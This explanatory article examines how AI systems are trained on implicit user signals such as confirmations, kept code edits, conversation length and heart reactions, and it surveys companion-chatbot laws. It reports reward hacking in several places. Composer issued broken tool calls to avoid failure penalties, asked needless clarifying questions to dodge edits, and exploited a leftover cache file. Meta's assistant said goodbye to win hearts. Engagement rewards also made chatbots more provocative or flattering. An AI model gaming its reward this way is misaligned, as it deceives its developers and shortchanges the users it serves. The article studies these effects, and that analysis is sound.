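Comparing confirmations assumes that customers of both policies are equally likely to report a success. If B got 36 per cent of the customers whose problems it solved to confirm, perhaps by asking more warmly, it would have 202 confirmations, more than A. Reid put the share of customers who confirm at 30 to 40 per cent, so a difference of this size is plausible.

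Customers may also confirm a resolution too early. For example, a customer may thank Fin for password reset instructions before trying them. B would need only 14 more of these mistaken confirmations than A to score higher.

Intercom's experiments with response times show that the "resolved" label can change even when the answer stays the same. Intercom delayed Fin's replies by 5 to 20 seconds in a tenth of conversations. The results surprised the team, so it ran two more experiments, which had similar results. Reid said that slower replies almost always lead to more resolutions, including confirmed ones. A likely reason, given on the podcast The Experimentation Edge, is that a short delay makes the AI seem to be doing real work. WSN (2026) reported a similar effect in a university study, where 240 participants rated slower replies as more useful and intelligent although the text was identical.

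This complicates training, because longer answers take longer to produce. Reid noted that a longer answer may appear to resolve more conversations only because the customer waited for it. A resolution model trained on such data could therefore reward padding, even though the effect came from the delay rather than the length. Intercom's separate reward for suitable length may help to prevent this. Delay is unlikely to explain the results for Apex 1.0, which replied 0.6 seconds faster than its nearest competitor.

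### Checking on the customers who left

Confirmations leave out most of the customers Fin has helped, so a company may still want to find out what happened to those who didn't confirm, for example by checking whether they come back. Fin cancels a resolution when a customer returns to the same conversation, and it separately reports how often customers start a *new* conversation within 24, 48 or 72 hours of a resolution.

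Subtracting these customers from the resolved total may not be enough to change the ranking. Suppose 30 per cent of the silent failures in the example return within three days. A loses 30 resolutions and B loses 54, leaving 670 and 686, so B is still ahead. The order changes only if more than half of the silent failures come back. The repeat contacts are more useful as a separate warning, because B has nearly twice as many.

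The check also delays the final label by up to three days, and it makes two kinds of error. Some customers return with an unrelated question, which makes a good answer look bad. Others call instead, find the answer elsewhere or stop using the product, so the check misses their unresolved problems. A company that rewarded its model for low repeat contact would also reward answers that discourage customers from asking again.

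Auditors can find failures that never led to another contact by reading a random sample of the conversations that ended in silence. In the example, 20 per cent of A's assumed resolutions are failures, compared with 33 per cent of B's. If the auditors judged every case correctly, about 190 conversations from each policy would usually be enough to detect the difference. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 32 hours. That is manageable for comparing two models before a release, but labelling hundreds of thousands of training conversations in the same way would take many thousands of hours.

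A company could use a small audit to adjust the reward. If the audit found that 80 per cent of A's silent customers had their problems solved, each assumed resolution could count as 0.8 instead of 1, which would give A its true total of 600. But the same discount would give B 629, though B solved only 560. The discount has to be estimated from the current model's conversations, so the company must repeat the audit as training changes the model.

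Human readers have the same limits as a language-model judge. If they have access to the business's records, they can check whether a refund went through, but not whether advice on fixing a printer worked. A quicker method, suggested in the second forum thread, is to export a month of conversations and look for ones that customers reopened or that staff joined after Fin's answer. The person who suggested it estimates that this takes 15 minutes, but the export wouldn't show which customers gave up without contacting anyone.

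The company could instead write to a random sample of silent customers a few days later and ask whether the problem was solved. By then they would have had time to try the advice. Many wouldn't reply, though, and those who had given up on the company might be the least likely to.

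## A coding assistant trained on what its users do next

When a support customer stops replying, the company can only guess whether its advice worked. A coding assistant writes its code into the programmer's files, so the company that makes the editor can see whether she keeps it. Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI, trains its models on this kind of evidence.

It began with Tab, a small model that predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion she accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If p is the chance that she accepts, showing a suggestion earns on average

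0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should show only suggestions with a better than 25 per cent chance. The trained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. For the same number of requests, that means programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

### A new version every five hours

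Composer is a much larger model that works as an agent, reading files, editing code and running commands to carry out a request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor had begun to train it on live use as well. Their main reason was that model developers can realistically simulate a programmer's computer but can't do the same for the person using it.

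Cursor serves its users a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor's software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Cursor then adjusts the model's weights and runs a set of tests on the new version, including CursorBench, whose tasks come from Cursor's engineers' own coding sessions. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version to users and repeats the cycle, which takes about five hours.

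Cursor first trains the model in simulated coding sessions and does live training last. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that live training can't produce a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give it feedback.

### Fresh data and large batches

Tab's training uses a *policy gradient*, which estimates how to change the model's weights to raise the average reward:

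gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of ln π(reply))

Here π(reply) is the probability the model gave to its reply. The formula holds only if the average covers replies from the current model. After an update, though, the recorded replies come from the previous model. Suppose a model asks a question in 5 per cent of conversations and users like these questions. Training raises the share to 30 per cent, and many of the extra questions annoy people. In the old records users still like the questions, so training on those records again would raise the share further. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of over-optimisation as one reason to keep the cycle short.

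The reward was also noisy, even with on-policy data, so each update needed a large batch. In simulation, a developer can have the model try the same task 16 times. If a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and only one try succeeds, the average is −0.875. The success is then 1.875 above average and each failure only 0.125 below it, so the comparison accounts for the task's difficulty. A live user's request produces only one try. If the average reward across all users is 0.5, a failure on that hard task counts as 1.5 below average, although almost any reply would have failed.

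Such errors cancel out only over many conversations, which is why the batches are large. Cassano said that live training is inefficient because the very large, fully on-policy updates leave Cursor's processors idle for long periods.

### What the A/B test measured

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives each version to a random share of users. The test covered people who used Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.

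| Measure | Change | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's edits persist in the codebase | +2.28% | The user kept the code | Bugs she hasn't noticed |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | She complained or reported an error | Users who fix the code themselves or give up |
| Latency | −10.3% | How long she waited | Whether the result was any good |

These gains are small, but they will add up if Cursor can repeat them several times a day. Cursor doesn't report the starting rates or margins of error. If the changes are relative and 10 per cent of conversations originally contained a dissatisfied follow-up, the new share would be 9.7 per cent. A test would need about 140,000 conversations with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, and few companies have enough users for this.

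Jackson and colleagues don't say how long an edit had to last to count as persistent. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe a similar measure, "Keep Rate", that Cursor uses to test the software around its models. It is the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor also has a language model read the user's next message. If the user moves on to the next feature, the agent probably did its job, but a pasted error report suggests it didn't.

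How a company counts lines can change the result. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 public projects to see whether programmers changed agents' code sooner than people's. For Devin, an autonomous coding agent, 15 of 22 ways of comparing code across projects showed earlier changes when the analysis treated every line as independent, but only 3 did when it accounted for lines in the same project often changing together. Random assignment protects Cursor's test from differences between projects, but counting each line separately would still treat one dissatisfied user who deletes a thousand lines as a thousand dissatisfied users.

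Persistence also covers only the edits that the model makes. A model that avoided difficult edits would have a higher persistence rate and would probably respond faster too. Cursor doesn't report whether both versions edited equally often in this test, so readers can't rule this out.

Tencent uses the same evidence differently in its code completion system, described in *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026). It trains the model to produce the code that the programmer eventually wrote where the model had made its suggestion, so the model learns what she wanted, not just that she disliked the suggestion. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. Echo treats the code as finished once she moves to another file or changes the surrounding lines, though she may not have run it yet.

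### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned to exploit two flaws in Cursor's reward. The first involved *tool calls*, the instructions the model issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call, so Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

The second involved the part of the reward based on edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because code it hadn't written could not lower its score.

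Cursor hasn't published the actual rewards. The table uses invented ones, with 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, to show why both tricks paid:

| Situation | Average reward for trying | Alternative | Its reward before the fix | Its reward after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, 20% chance of success | −0.6 | Broken tool call | None (discarded) | −1 |
| Clear request, 40% chance that the user keeps the edit | −0.2 | Clarifying question | 0 | −0.5 |
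| Ambiguous request, 10% chance that the user keeps the edit | −0.8 | Clarifying question | 0 | −0.5 |

Broken calls became more common because they were discarded, while failed attempts on hard tasks were still used in training. Each failed attempt made such attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible replies sum to 1, so as valid attempts became rarer, broken calls became more likely, even though the discarded examples had no direct effect on training. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

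The clarifying questions were harder to deal with, because Cursor wants the model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. Cursor said that a quirk in the reward meant the incentive never reversed, and that the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. With the invented rewards above, the fall would stop once the model made only edits that were more likely to succeed than fail.

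The fall could be steeper if training scored each edit against the average edit and gave every question a zero. Suppose three equally common kinds of edit earn 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the worst kind scores −0.3, less than a question. Once questions have replaced those edits, the average rises to 0.75, and the middle kind scores −0.15, which is also less than a question.

Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised, but it hasn't said what it changed. One possibility is the fixed penalty of 0.5 in the table. A question would then have a higher expected reward than an edit only if the edit had less than a 25 per cent chance of success. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists separate tests of how the model handles ambiguous prompts and whether it edits code when the user only wanted an answer.

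Tab's reward gives a zero for doing nothing, which is sensible because the programmer hasn't asked for a suggestion. With Composer, the programmer has made a request, and a zero for doing nothing lets the model avoid it. Fin's "resolved" label has the opposite fault of favouring guessing over asking.

Alibaba found a different kind of over-caution in Qoder NEXT, a model that suggests sequences of edits and is trained on what users accept, alter or reject. In an example from Alibaba Cloud's *The Next Evolution Toward Intelligent Editing*, the model correctly updates a user's record, then deletes it instead of saving it. Ordinary preference training penalised the whole sequence, including the correct step, and the model began to withhold good suggestions. Alibaba now applies the penalty only at the first step where the accepted and rejected sequences differ. It reports a 65 per cent higher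 acceptance rate, and the model no longer avoids errors by making fewer predictions.

### Whether live users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more incentive to hack its reward but makes the hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and will object, which alerts developers to the problem.

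This argument has some merit. If the code crashes, the user will probably paste in the error within the hour, which exposes failures that a flawed simulator could miss. Cassano also said that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and use tricks there that they don't use in production. Live training removes that difference because it takes place in production. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team calls users the most faithful verifiers and reports that training on their feedback raised the score on one private coding benchmark by 13.3 percentage points.

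But Cursor says it discovered the clarifying questions through monitoring. A user who gets a reasonable-looking question can't tell that the model is asking far more questions than it did last week. Cursor could see the trend because it had the figures for all users.

Simulations can also be protected against cheating better than the argument implies. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a simulated task in which the model had to rebuild a feature missing from a program. The model used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like, and monitoring tools detected this. The Qwen team combined similar monitoring with a filter for badly designed tasks, and the share of test tasks that its model solved by cheating fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, while the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent.

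The argument is weakest for defects that stay hidden. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras, where GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. This caused an error when the program ran, and a maintainer fixed it more than three weeks later. A label based on checking the edit after an hour or a day would have rewarded it. At one update every five hours, Composer would have gone through about 100 versions before the fix.

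The same team looked for problems in 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) by AI tools. Of the problems they could track, 22.7 per cent were still there in the latest version of the code. Most of the problems were matters of style and maintainability, so the figure is not a rate of serious bugs. But it shows that programmers leave a good deal of flawed code in place, and a persistence label marks all of it as good.

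Some flaws never bother the user. Another Copilot change that Liu and colleagues describe could have let an attacker run commands on the machine, but the program worked, so the user had no reason to complain.

Users can misjudge how much an assistant has helped them. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers thought Cursor had saved them 20 per cent of their time, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools of 2025 were much weaker, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but the error in judgment matters more for a reward. Checking code has also become more work. Cursor reports that the median size of a pull request (a set of changes submitted for review) more than doubled during 2026. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), less experienced developers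 report both the largest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing what agents write. They may therefore be the most likely to approve code that only looks right.

### Waiting longer for a label

Cursor could catch more defects by waiting before it labels an edit. But if it waited three weeks, it would be training the current model on outputs from a model about 100 versions older, and would lose the advantage of on-policy data. As a compromise, it could keep training on users' immediate reactions and use later outcomes only as a check, for example by counting how many of last month's edits later needed a bug fix.

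Such a count needs a reliable way to tell fixes from other changes. Xia and Miller found that agents' code lasted about as long as people's but needed more corrective changes. A label based on how long code lasted would have missed that difference. When Rahman and colleagues re-examined this work by applying the same design to their own data, the finding about corrections depended on which classifier they used to label the purpose of each change.

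Composer's users now respond within about an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours at a time. Training labels will then arrive later and less often, though each will reflect a user's response to a finished piece of work.

That makes credit assignment harder. In Composer 2.5's simulated training, one call to a tool that doesn't exist, among hundreds of valid calls, barely changes the final reward. Cursor therefore goes back to that turn and inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools. The model gives the wrong call a lower probability with the hint, and Cursor trains it to give similar probabilities without the hint. This works if someone knows which turn went wrong. An error message immediately identifies a call to a missing tool, but there is no such signal for the turn that introduced a bug discovered three weeks later.

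## Social chatbots: rewarding long chats and warm reactions

A company can check whether a programmer keeps or deletes a coding agent's work, but someone chatting with a fictional character isn't trying to complete a task. The chatbot company can only record how long the user chats, whether they return the next day, and whether they tap a heart. Companies call this *engagement*, and both Chai Research and Meta have used it as a reward.

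### Chai and the reply that keeps the user talking

Chai runs an app on which millions of people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on users' behavior. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it dull.

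Their main label marks a reply as good if the user sends at least K messages after it. If K is 2 and the chatbot has written six replies, the first four are good and the last two are bad. A second label marks a reply as bad if the user pressed the button for a new version. A third uses ratings of one to four stars, which the app requests for 5 per cent of replies.

The first two labels cost nothing to collect, but a user may stop writing for reasons unrelated to the reply, such as her bus arriving. Chai also limits non-paying users to 70 messages a day, so the last reply before the limit may get a bad label even if it is good.

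The reward model was a small classifier built on GPT-2. Chai used it only to pick the highest-scoring of four replies to each message, not to retrain the chatbot. This best-of-n sampling is a mild form of optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most ln 4 − 3/4 (about 0.64). The results are therefore weak evidence of what full reinforcement learning on the same reward would do.

Even so, the average conversation became much longer. Reward models trained on 12 million examples lengthened it by 51 per cent with the continuation label and by 21 per cent with the retry label. (The abstract gives a figure of up to 70 per cent, which appears in none of the paper's tables.) Training on star ratings lengthened it by at most 10 per cent. Users gave the top mark to 84 per cent of the replies they rated, and a reward model that predicted only whether a reply would get the top mark produced no clear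 gain.

Irvine and colleagues then gave groups of new users one of three reward models, or none, and followed them for thirty days. These are the changes relative to having no reward model:

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Replies the user regenerates | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
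| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Of the three labels, the one that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points, so the order of the first two rows is likely but not certain. One possible reason for the ranking is that a request for a new reply clearly signals dissatisfaction, while a user may end a chat for any reason. A company that chose a reward model by conversation length alone would have picked the worst of the three for retention, which Irvine and colleagues call the measure that commercial developers often want to optimise.

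The averages also leave out the heaviest users. Of 531,044 conversations on one day in October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, while 0.1 per cent had more than 5,000. A few very long conversations would have dominated any average, so the team included only conversations of up to 100 messages. The training data, however, contained one example for every chatbot reply, so a conversation of 5,000 messages supplied about 500 times as many examples as one of ten. Unless Chai corrected for this, its reward model learned mostly what keeps very heavy users talking.

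Slower replies also affected the measure, but in the opposite direction to Intercom's experiments. One extra second of delay shortened Chai's conversations by 3 per cent, and two seconds by 6 per cent. Someone chatting for fun has no reason to take a pause as a sign that the chatbot is working on their request.

### What different labels did to BlenderBot

Chai's tests don't show how the chosen replies kept people talking. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) examined the replies themselves in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They used 3.1 million messages that people sent to BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta put online in 2022, along with its replies.

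Pang and colleagues tried several labels for a good reply: the user answered at all, the user's answer was long, or an emotion classifier classed the answer as positive or joyful. They also tried the number of messages still to come and the number of words in them, but how long a conversation continues evidently depends on much more than one reply. Their models could not predict either number from a single reply with even 60 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, so the researchers dropped both labels.

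For each remaining label they trained a classifier and used it to pick the best of 20 BlenderBot replies to a recorded conversation. Five crowdworkers then compared the chosen reply with BlenderBot's ordinary one. GPT-3.5 judged whether replies were controversial, unfriendly or asking for information, and its verdicts matched the researchers' own more than 90 per cent of the time. The lead in the table is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost:

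| Label for a good reply | Lead over ordinary reply | Asks for information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User answered | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User wrote at least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| User wrote at least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

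Rewarding the chatbot whenever the user answered, which is Chai's continuation label with K set to 1, made its replies no better in the crowdworkers' judgment and made more of them controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that a provocative reply prompts the user to send one more message. Rewards for any answer, or for a long one, count angry messages too. Requiring the answer to be joyful removes the incentive to provoke, and the share of controversial replies fell by half.

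The percentages come in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 replies per label. On that assumption, the rise in controversial replies from 17 to 24.5 per cent narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, and the rise in unfriendly ones could easily be due to chance. The fall from 17 to 8.5 per cent is less likely to be due to chance. So the evidence that rewarding joy makes a chatbot milder is stronger than the evidence that rewarding answers makes it provocative.

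Crowdworkers preferred the replies chosen to draw long answers by 12 points, the largest lead of all, even though GPT-3.5 marked more of those replies as unfriendly than it did BlenderBot's ordinary ones. This suggests that human approval may not expose a bad label. Pang and colleagues point out that mildness has drawbacks too, since a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as a user's anger about an injustice.

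Every label increased the number of replies that asked for information. A question is an easy way to get an answer. With some labels, more of these questions were off topic. Nobody held a live conversation with the new versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would tire of the questions.

### Meta's reward for hearts

In its Meta AI assistant, Meta tried a label based on warm reactions instead of whether the user keeps chatting. Users can press and hold a reply and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward.

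Users give hearts to only about one reply in a thousand. The team collected a million examples, raised the share of them with hearts to 10 per cent, and trained a classifier on them. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the classifier scores the one with a heart higher 85 per cent of the time. Its average score also predicted the change in hearts in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the assistant.

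None of these replies came in pairs, so the team tested whether training without pairs made a model worse at ranking answers. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one answer from each pair, and trained a classifier to tell the good answers they had kept from the bad ones. It was only 3 per cent less accurate at ranking answers than a reward model trained on the pairs.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with *retention*, which here means using Meta AI again in the second week. A user's odds of returning were 8 per cent higher if the share of first-day replies with hearts was ten percentage points higher. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5 per cent. Cheerful people may tap more hearts and also return more often, so this doesn't show that hearts make users return. Ten points is also an enormous difference when the average share is 0.1 per cent. The strongest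 version in the live test below raised the share by 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02 per cent even if hearts did make users return.

The team trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on three rewards at once, each with its own set of prompts. The helpfulness reward, learned from paid raters, had a weight of 0.7, and the safety reward had a weight of 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users:

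| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | about 100 | about 110 | about 128 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Heart reactions rose by 9.7 per cent at the lower weight and 28 per cent at the higher one. The larger increase is clearly real, but the smaller one is only just distinguishable from no change. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

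Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4 and 16 per cent, but percentages of a reward model's score mean little. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a drop of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the original version's answer about 56 per cent of the time, which is a noticeable loss for a gain of 28 hearts per 100,000 replies.

The rise in goodbyes was reward hacking. People tend to give a heart as they finish a conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The policy learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over. One version answered a user's greeting with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you" and wished her a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said goodbye repeatedly.

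Goodbyes can explain only a little of the gain. If a goodbye still doubles the chance of a heart, two extra goodbyes per hundred replies would raise the total number of hearts by about 2 per cent, far less than the actual 28 per cent. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks. The reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, so the heart reward itself would not have prevented cheerful but false replies. The model also tended to give proper refusals lower scores, since people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused them.

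Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, whereas BlenderBot asked more questions under every label. The timing of the approval explains the difference. Whether or not the user wants to keep talking, a label based on their next message rewards replies that keep the conversation open, while a heart given at the end rewards replies that close it.

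Meta limited the problem by testing several weights and judged 0.1 a reasonable balance. The team also proposed rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. A goodbye would then still earn the reward if the user was leaving, but not if they had just said hello.

### Why people come back

Using a companion app is voluntary, so a person who opens one every day for a month presumably gets something out of it. Irvine and colleagues rely on this argument when they assume that people who enjoy a chatbot will talk longer and return. The argument has some force, because users spend their own time on a role-play, while a paid rater can only guess whether a stranger enjoyed it. Retention is also harder to exploit than a heart reaction, since one friendly goodbye won't keep someone coming back for thirty days.

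Retention also counts users who return because they find an app hard to leave. In short experiments, a session with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, according to *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a digest published by an app maker. But in a twelve-month study of more than 2,000 adults, heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted heavier use. If each does cause the other, an app could make some of its users lonelier, and its retention could rise as a result.

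People who confide in a chatbot may be at particular risk. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a study led by Yutong Zhang of Stanford that found the lowest well-being among users who told their AI companions most about themselves, particularly those with few people to talk to. Confiding in a machine may do harm, or unhappy people may have more to confide and fewer listeners. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) summarises another 2026 paper, which argues that the benefits and risks fall on different people. If so, the average could rise even though some users were harmed, and the company would see only the average.

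The evidence does not justify the word "addiction". *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but did not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. This grief doesn't show whether the bond was harmful, because people also grieve for things that were good for them.

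These findings concern heavy use, whatever its cause. To test whether rewarding engagement does harm, a company could run a longer version of Chai's thirty-day test and ask each group about loneliness as well as counting who came back. The company could then see whether the people making the extra visits were better off.

### Laws on engagement

China has restricted the design of emotionally engaging chatbots since 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the rules, which cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service or work assistants. Providers must not design a service to replace real social contact or induce addiction. They also must not pander to users in ways that make them dependent and damage their relationships. They must remind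 users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and they must not keep the conversation going when someone asks to leave.

The rules don't forbid rewarding long conversations as such. But a reward specifies exactly what a company is training its chatbot to do, so a provider that rewarded its model for every extra message would have trouble arguing that heavy use was an accident. The rules also require separate consent before a provider trains on sensitive personal information from conversations. That could remove much of the data, because people tell companion chatbots about their health and love lives.

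Enforcement may be weaker than the rules' wording suggests. Fines reach only 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, although regulators can also order a service to stop. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that the required safety assessment covers how long people use a service but has no separate category for emotional dependence. Even so, Doubao and Qwen, the two largest consumer AI apps in China, quickly closed the custom personas that users had built, and some people lost a companion modelled on a dead relative. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed Doubao users to another of its apps, which is built for chatting with personas.

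American states have concentrated on children. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure, plus a reminder every three hours to take a break when the operator knows the user is a minor. Washington's and Oregon's laws go further but don't take effect until 1 January 2027 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Washington's will require operators to take reasonable measures against techniques that make a chatbot prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The National Law Review gives the examples of prompting a child to come back for more support and praising the child excessively. A model trained on users' heart reactions could easily learn to praise excessively.

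New York's governor signed a broader law on 28 October 2026. It bars twelve categories of chatbot features for minors and for anyone whose age the company hasn't checked, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation (Bot Mutiny, *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors*, 2026). The restricted features include flattery and simulated emotions (Brinsa, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, 2026). In a memo, the bill's sponsor objects to chatbots that act sad when young users leave, so that guilt keeps them talking. These state laws regulate how chatbots behave with children, so a company may still train on conversation length if the resulting behavior stays within the rules. For adults who have proved their age, Just Security found no American statute comparable to China's rule against inducing dependence.

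## Labels read from users' next messages in public chat logs

People who chat with a general-purpose assistant rarely rate its answers, but they often write another message, which can show what they thought of the last answer. For example, a user who replies "I asked for Python, not C++" is complaining. Much of the public research on such follow-ups uses WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used these conversations to train a reward model without asking anyone to compare two answers.

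### How often a follow-up contains feedback

Peng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B sort 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82 per cent contained no explicit feedback on the previous answer, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent were positive. The researchers read some of the messages without feedback and found that 86 per cent were new requests and the rest were related questions.

Other researchers have found much more feedback in the same source. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort WildChat messages and found that about 36 per cent of those after a user's first message asked the model to try again and added some guidance or feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations in full and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. Different definitions probably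 explain most of the gap. Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request or a request for more detail as negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues required an explicit complaint. All three teams found that praise is rare.

Silence is hard to interpret, because a user may like an answer and move on without saying so. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) therefore treats whether the user liked the answer and whether she reacts at all as separate variables. This matters if users notice some faults more than others. If they report 60 per cent of crashing programs but only 10 per cent of wrong historical dates, for example, a reward model trained on their complaints would learn much more about crashes than about dates.

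### Five levels of satisfaction

After removing very long conversations, trivial questions and requests that needed tools or images, Peng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B assign each follow-up to one of five levels:

| Level | Example of a follow-up | Label used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "No, that's not what I need." | 1 |
| Error correction | "You calculated the last step wrong." | 2 |
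| Neutral or ambiguous | "Okay, next question." | None |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

They then relabelled a neutral message as positive if it came within two turns of an approving one and was similar in meaning. They assumed that someone who praises an answer and stays on the same subject was probably content with the neighboring answers too. This added 12,310 positive labels, an increase of 29 per cent. They checked 20 cases, and 90 per cent supported the assumption, but with such a small sample the true rate could also be about 70 per cent.

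The labelling model was instructed to rely on strong evidence in the user's message and to choose the neutral level when in doubt. If the message was unclear, however, the model could base the label on its own opinion of the answer rather than the user's, marking a good answer as positive engagement or a poor one as a rejection.

Peng and colleagues don't report how often the model used this exception, but judging by the totals, it may have been common. In the first sample, negative messages outnumbered positive ones 17 to 1. In WildFB, the finished dataset of 186,000 answers, the ratio is only about 2.4 to 1. Without the recovered positives, it would be roughly 3 to 1. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) used another model, Qwen3-32B, to label 30,000 reactions from WildFB, and the model marked about half of them unclear.

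### From levels to a score

WildReward learns from single answers. For each one it estimates three probabilities: that the user's label y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss, known as *ordinal regression*, is

loss = −Σ [I(y > k) ln P(y > k) + (1 − I(y > k)) ln(1 − P(y > k))], summed over k = 1, 2, 3

where I(y > k) is 1 if the label is above k and 0 if it isn't. In words, the model answers three yes-or-no questions about the label, and the loss for each is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The final score is

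score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The score is 2.6, between a correction and positive engagement. If the true label is 3, the loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.9, or 0.72. If the user rejected the answer outright, the loss is −ln 0.1 − ln 0.4 − ln 0.9, or 3.32.

Training uses only the order of the levels. The final score, however, adds one point per level, so the gap between a rejection and a correction counts the same as the gap between engagement and satisfaction.

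A score of 2.6 is meaningful on its own, unlike a Bradley-Terry score, so a developer could use one threshold to filter answers to different requests. Peng and colleagues tested this on 948 WildChat answers. WildReward was better than models trained on pairs at scoring answers with positive feedback above unrelated answers with negative feedback. The test favored WildReward somewhat, because the test labels came from nearly the same procedure as WildReward's training data. Two of the researchers had also removed complaints that they attributed to personal taste.

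### Complaints about justified refusals

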